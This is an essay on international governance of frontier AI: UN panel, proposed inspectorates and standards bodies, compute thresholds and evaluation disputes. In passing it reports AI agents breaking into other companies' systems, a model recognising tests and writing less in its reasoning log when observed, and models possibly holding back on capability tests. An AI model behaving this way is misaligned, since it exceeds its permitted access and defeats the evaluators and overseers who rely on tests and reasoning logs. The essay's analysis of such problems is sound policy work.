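### Does restraint keep rivals reading?

Ressa argued that governments in Washington and Beijing could both use a report that told neither what to do. Some evidence from the Chinese side supports this. Two Chinese and two American members signed the July report, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the September brief's findings in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) without objecting to any of them. But the brief was about a failure at American companies, as Xinhua mentioned twice, so Beijing had little reason to object. A brief about a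 Chinese system would be a better test.

Avoiding policy recommendations has had little visible effect on American support. The United States voted against the UN panel and stopped backing the safety report, though neither had recommended a policy. Recommendations might have driven away more governments, but no one can tell from these cases how many.

The argument against limiting scientists to describing dangers starts from the panel's "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes Guterres saying "the cost of waiting is rising". If scientists see a danger coming but are only allowed to describe it, governments may lose months working out a response the scientists could have suggested.

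The incident at OpenAI supports this argument less than it might seem to. When the panel warned in July that agents might violate their instructions, OpenAI's agents were already doing so, and a recommendation in the same report would have come too late to stop them. Within weeks of the brief, the open letter that Bengio signed gave governments the advice that the panel could not give. As long as other experts can make recommendations, the ban on the panel doing so probably delays advice only slightly. However, those experts have no UN mandate, so a government can ignore them more easily.

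The search for consensus probably does more harm. A panel that publishes only what 40 people can agree on is like the reluctant adviser in the example of the new disease, whose silence still left an 18 per cent chance of danger. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss if the danger were real is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 5 per cent (1 ÷ 20). A government that waited for the adviser to speak would therefore miss a worthwhile precaution, and would do so more often if the adviser were more cautious.

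The panel could reduce this problem without recommending anything. It could report minority views, as the safety report does, and state how many members hold them. It could also say what each option would cost and which of the failures at OpenAI it would have prevented, much as Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed for climate policy, and leave the choice to governments. If the panel did this, the ban on recommendations would seem worth keeping, because it gives the panel its best chance of winning over governments that are still undecided about it.

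The timing of their next annual report may make members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI more cautious. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The UN General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during the session opening that September.

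## Proposed bodies to set standards for AI and verify compliance

The UN's scientists can describe a dangerous AI system, but neither they nor any other international organisation can make anyone test it or switch it off. Since 2023, company executives, researchers and governments have proposed bodies that would write safety rules for the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and check compliance. The main difference between the proposals is that some bodies would judge a model or the company that built it, while others would judge only the government that regulates the company.

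### The menu of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict the release of models. Guterres soon supported the idea. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) objected that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of catastrophe distracted people from harms already happening. The objection weakened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, though the break-in was far from catastrophic.

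That July, Lewis Ho and colleagues set out a wider choice in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and two of the political scientists discussed earlier, Duncan Snidal and Allison Carnegie. They described four kinds of body:

- a commission that would establish what experts agree on, as the climate panel does;
- an organisation that would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance;
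- a partnership that would spread access to useful AI, much as vaccine alliances do with medicines;
- a joint research project on AI safety, with the computing power and access to models that most academics lack.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now do roughly the commission's work. Only the standards organisation would have to judge anyone, and governments have not created it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single world body had faded by March 2024, because the problems were too varied and relations between governments too difficult. It said many people expected several overlapping institutions. The search resumed in the summer of 2026, after several companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other people's computers.

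### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They want companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

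The leaders' call for global oversight is cautiously worded. "Explore" commits nobody to act, and "enable verification" leaves open who would do the verifying. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the leaders did not specify any thresholds or create an agency.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The United States and China, which lead the development of AI, were absent from the start, as were Britain and France.

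Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN. But according to the Romanian outlet DC News's summary of his Politico interview, he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely for being part of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject.

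Almost every country belongs to the UN, which is the best evidence a new body could offer that it does not serve one side. The difficulty for Stubb is that membership of the UN family would count against the body in Washington. The Trump administration would accept the G7 more easily, but the G7 does not include China. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain, which holds its presidency in 2027, plans to put AI high on the agenda.

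On 17 September 2026, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *Time* that governments had managed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Üzümcü led the OPCW when its members voted to let the staff name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Both had signed a 2025 appeal for "red lines" that no AI developer may cross. Its supporters wanted governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. Four months before that deadline, governments had agreed on no such limits, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

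The letter that Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed in October is more specific. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the signatories came from 34 countries. The international body they propose would set standards for containment and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. The signatories had little faith in voluntary promises. A month earlier, six companies had signed an accord with the White House that contained safety commitments but no formal means of enforcing them.

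Governments have so far made more voluntary promises. On 9 November France launched the Paris call, in which companies agree to some independent testing and governments agree to help build a public collection of risk assessments in a common format. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

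### Judging a laboratory or judging a government

An AI inspectorate modelled on nuclear inspection would send staff into laboratories and data centres to check whether a company was training the models it had declared and keeping within agreed limits. It would claim to be neutral in establishing facts, because its inspectors would apply the same test to models in California and Hangzhou and leave governments to decide how to respond.

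Inspectors do not have to be neutral if each side sends its own. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China let each other inspect whole laboratories. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly sent inspectors to each other's bases, so neither had to trust anyone else to be impartial. This arrangement suits two rivals with comparable programmes, but other countries, such as Kenya, would have to rely on what the United States or China told them.

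In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and was another of Ho's co-authors, proposed a standards body that would judge only governments. He offers it as an alternative to a binding treaty between the United States and China, which he thinks is out of reach for now. The body might require governments to ban models that create serious biological risks, to make companies submit to outside safety evaluations, and to allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision. Its staff would then check whether each country had put the rules into law.

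Trager's main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, not a treaty. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, but does not inspect banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks elsewhere then charge more for dealing with those countries or stop dealing with them. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

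For AI, the penalty would be lost trade. Under Trager's proposal, members would trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and importers could refuse AI products from poorly regulated places. The body's staff could monitor compliance using data from companies that rent out computing power. Trager believes governments could set up such a body within months.

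There is some evidence that listing works. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on FATF's lists criminalized terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. It is much harder to establish whether less money reached terrorists.

Governments can pass a law and not apply it, so checking compliance may not be as easy as Trager argues it would be because laws are public. In 2016 FATF's assessors found that the United States did not comply with the rule on identifying who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, and FATF raised the US rating in 2024. The following year the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement. Since 2013 FATF has tried to assess how well laws work as well as their content, which takes much more judgement. The World Bank's Doing Business staff had the same trouble when they scored regulations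 on paper.

Such a body would claim to be neutral between governments and to have no opinion about any company's model. This would keep its staff out of the most bitter technical arguments, but they would know less than an inspector about what is happening inside the laboratories.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

Government laboratories that test AI models already have some of the expertise that either design would need. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit of 2023. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to develop shared ways of testing advanced models.

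Governments then began to remove the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its emphasis shifted under President Trump towards national security and strategic competition, according to an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

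The network probably changed its name to one the Trump administration would accept. "Safety" implies that a product may be dangerous and should be restricted, while nearly everyone can support better measurement. Louis and Maertens observed the same move at the UN's labour and environment agencies. The new name may have helped keep the United States in the network, but the members still have to decide which dangers matter enough to measure, for example whether to test for hacking skill, the effect of chatbots on children, or both.

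The institutes publish research and test models but do not rule on whether anyone has broken a commitment. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, proposes an international agency that would host the network permanently and extend its work to poorer countries. A coalition of willing governments could start the agency without waiting for the rest. This proposal is probably the easiest to carry out, because it would involve people who already work together.

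### What an inspector could count

Outsiders are more likely to trust a finding if they can check it. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, and another laboratory can weigh it again. An AI inspector could do something similar with computing power. A common estimate of the work needed to train a model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could create risks across society if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about that many to train on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Using chips and electricity leaves evidence, so inspectors could check a company's declaration against its data centres.

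But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months). At that rate, a company could match today's models in two years with an eighth of the computing. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk nearly as fast. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more companies, or dangerous models would fall below it.

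Evaluators can instead test what a model does, but a model can behave differently when it is observed, whereas plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. Around half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote much less in the log of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

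Tests can show that a model has an ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have held back, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. An AI inspectorate could therefore defend a finding that a model had crossed a threshold more confidently than a finding that it had not. A country needs the second kind of finding to reassure its rivals.

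Biological weapons control may be a closer precedent for AI than nuclear arms control, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for medicine and for weapons, and the dangerous product can be copied. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial secrets. American officials could raise the same objections to inspections of AI laboratories.

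The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* adds that AI depends on data, methods and people in many countries, so no body could control it the way the nuclear agency's members control uranium. It cites a company in China that was making advanced chips within a year of American restrictions meant to prevent this. This is a reasonable concern about Trager's trade penalties, but chipmaking still depends on equipment from a handful of countries, and satellites can see the buildings needed to train the largest models.

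### Who would choose the threshold

A narrow task is easier for rivals to accept. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a UN Foundation newsletter, calls aviation the best example. When more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944 to agree on rules for civil flying, the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes and control fares. They never settled this, but their experts agreed on air traffic control, pilots' licences and weather reports. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," one American delegate told reporters. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has looked after the technical rules ever since, and governments still bargain over routes separately.

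The newsletter proposes the same division for AI, with a world body for safety and smaller groups for disputes over chips and exports. But safety is harder to separate from those disputes in AI than it was in aviation. A common format for weather reports did not decide whether Pan Am or a British airline would dominate the Atlantic, whereas a limit on the most capable models would apply to a few American and Chinese companies and could decide which of them leads.

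Companies currently choose most of the thresholds. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading developers have said when a model would be powerful enough to need extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. A company can change its own threshold if a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection.

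Specialists could estimate how much easier a model makes it to attack a power station, but they could not calculate how much extra risk is acceptable, just as the nuclear agency's engineers could not derive the figure of 8 kg of plutonium from physics alone. Governments also disagree about which risks to count. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a sharp difference between rich and poor countries over what makes AI dangerous. A body that tested only for hacking and biological weapons would have a conveniently narrow task, but governments worried about jobs, or about being shut out of the technology, would think it ignored their concerns.

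### Staff who know the models

The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that make them, and those companies decide who may inspect the models. Some companies have begun giving outside evaluators the same access as their own employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants this to be the first step towards shared standards and eventually global agreements, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded American oversight body, modelled on the one that brokers fund to regulate themselves.

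Evaluators are more useful when they have good access, but if a company can withdraw that access, they have a reason to be tactful, much as the WHO had in January 2020. A secretariat would need a legal right of entry, which only national governments can give it, and enough money to keep staff who could earn several times as much at OpenAI. Borrowing experts from the national institutes would be quicker, but it could raise suspicions of spying, as the UN's team in Iraq did.

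Trager's design avoids part of this problem, because lawyers can check a country's laws without access to a laboratory. It leaves the rest of the problem to national regulators, who may be no more independent. When the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 Max, it left much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. Boeing was hurrying to catch up with Airbus and played down the importance of a new control system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The United States had excellent aviation laws throughout, so a body that checked only governments' rules would have rated it highly.

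### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept the findings

The United States and China both have something to gain from cooperating on AI safety. Neither government wants criminals to obtain a model that can design a virus, and according to Trager, the Chinese developer Tencent has discovered rogue agents of its own. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, senior officials promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

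Their public positions are much further apart. A week before those talks, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China's foreign ministry replied by criticising "confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for global governance (both quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI firms*).

China's support for global governance costs it little while the United States refuses, and no inspector has yet asked to enter a Chinese laboratory.

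China and the United States have also each been forming their own group of countries. China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 member countries. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Most of the countries that Trager would rely on to withhold equipment are American allies. Unless China helped to write the standards, it could reasonably regard a grey list as disguised American export controls.

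Trager expects the United States and China to join if enough of their trading partners do. That is possible, since the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grew from 16 members to 40, and China joined it in 2007. But FATF's founders already controlled the banks that everyone else needed. A Project Syndicate essay summarised by PYMNTS suggests that a group of middle-sized countries could make access to their markets depend on safety rules. The group would have to be ready to do without the best American models if the United States refused to follow the rules.

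The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* takes a harsher view, arguing that American power did more than any treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because allies under American protection did not need their own. There is a lot of truth in this, but inspectors were still useful, since the United States wanted to know what its allies and enemies were doing and other governments would not have taken its word. The argument does suggest that an AI inspectorate would work only as long as the strongest powers wanted its findings.

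The two governments would most easily accept findings about accidents. ICAO's rules separate investigating a crash from deciding who should pay or go to prison, so that pilots and airlines report mistakes early. The scientists' register of incidents could work the same way, and a body that published its own mistakes there would be easier to believe. The method works less well when a government is at fault. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, the aviation rules let Iran lead the investigation. Iran blamed an error by an air-defence unit, and Ukraine and Canada rejected its report as inadequate.

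### A model just above the threshold

Suppose governments have agreed that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete at least half of a set of 200 hacking tasks. A new model completes 104. Its home government disputes the result, saying the evaluators gave the model too many attempts and access to tools that customers will not have.

The government might have a point. If the model's true success rate were exactly 50 per cent, luck alone would give it 104 or more about 31 per cent of the time. To measure the rate to within one percentage point, evaluators would need roughly 9,600 tasks. The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves a certain task one time in ten will usually fail it on a single try. With ten independent tries, its chance of solving it at least once is

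1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Evaluators have to decide how many attempts a test should allow, and further testing cannot settle this for them. The number depends on whose behaviour the test should imitate, since an ordinary customer may try once and a patient criminal would try all night.

In a nuclear-style inspectorate, staff would probably repeat the test with the home government's experts watching. They would also need a rule for close results. If they limited false alarms to 5 per cent, they could act only on a score of 113 or more. They would then clear this model, and would miss a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent almost two-thirds of the time. If they treated any score above 100 as a violation, they would wrongly accuse many models. A board of governments would vote on whatever they reported, and its members might be more lenient toward an ally. If the home government were the United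 States or China, it could veto any penalty in the Security Council.

Under reciprocal inspections, the rival's own experts would have run the test, and each side would believe its own result. With no third party to ask, the rival could only threaten to stop observing its own limits.

Trager's standards body would check whether a company's home country required independent testing and whether its regulator had followed the procedure, but would not look at the model's test score. If the regulator heard the company's objection to the score and accepted it, the country would pass and the company could release the model. Assessors might later notice that the regulator always sided with its own companies and put the country on a grey list. Other governments could act sooner. In March 2019, China grounded the Boeing 737 Max two days before the United States did, and dozens of countries followed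 China while American officials still insisted it was safe.

The network of institutes could run the test jointly and publish the scores for one, ten and a hundred attempts, with and without the special tools, but give no verdict. This might help more than a ruling, because people would then disagree about which attacker to worry about instead of arguing about the evaluators' honesty.

The leaders' call suggests a milder use of thresholds, in which governments meet once a model crosses one. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary meeting, so governments could set the threshold low, and the home government would have less reason to fight over two percentage points. But ministers might get used to such meetings and do nothing at them.

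Whether a company can release a model during a dispute over its capabilities may matter more than who wins the dispute. The scientists who signed the October letter want companies to keep models with advanced hacking skills off outside networks from the beginning. Under that rule, a dispute would delay the model's release, so the company would have a strong reason to help settle it. If companies may instead keep a model available until somebody proves that it is over the threshold, they gain more the longer the disagreement about method lasts.

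### The case for deciding by vote

Some critics would prefer openly political institutions. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticized the leaders' call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and wants them to enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives if necessary. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* objects to American plans, several written by company heads, that involve "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

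The argument for voting is that limits on AI distribute benefits and dangers between countries, so the people affected should have a say through representatives they can hold accountable. When the Security Council discussed AI's existential risks in 2026, it heard from technology executives and Bengio. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that the guest speakers included no women and nobody from civil society or the poorer countries. An assembly with seats for those countries would at least have put jobs and access to the technology on the agenda. Voting would also be more honest, because a losing government would know it had lost a political contest instead of being told that the science left no choice.

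The usual objection is that powerful countries would not join a body in which they could be outvoted. The United States has stayed in the UN Security Council and the IMF, where it can block major decisions, so it seems to object less to a body being political than to being outvoted.

Some questions should not go to a vote. A council of ministers could remove an unwelcome test score, as governments meeting in Berlin in 2014 removed charts from a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Staff should count how many tasks a model completed, and governments should decide how many are too many. The International Civil Aviation Organization works roughly this way. Specialists draft its safety standards, an elected council of governments adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and a country that will not follow a standard has to tell the others.

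Governments would still have to agree on how to weight votes. If each country had one vote, small countries could impose limits on technology they do not have. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States, with about 75 per cent of it, would outvote all the others combined. One compromise is the rule that the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, uses when its members cannot agree. A proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of members and of countries that provide 60 per cent of the money. An AI body might require the support of most countries and of countries with 90 per cent of the computing power. China has about 15 per cent, so either it or the United States could block any limit, but neither could impose one alone. If either blocked every limit, companies would go on setting their own.
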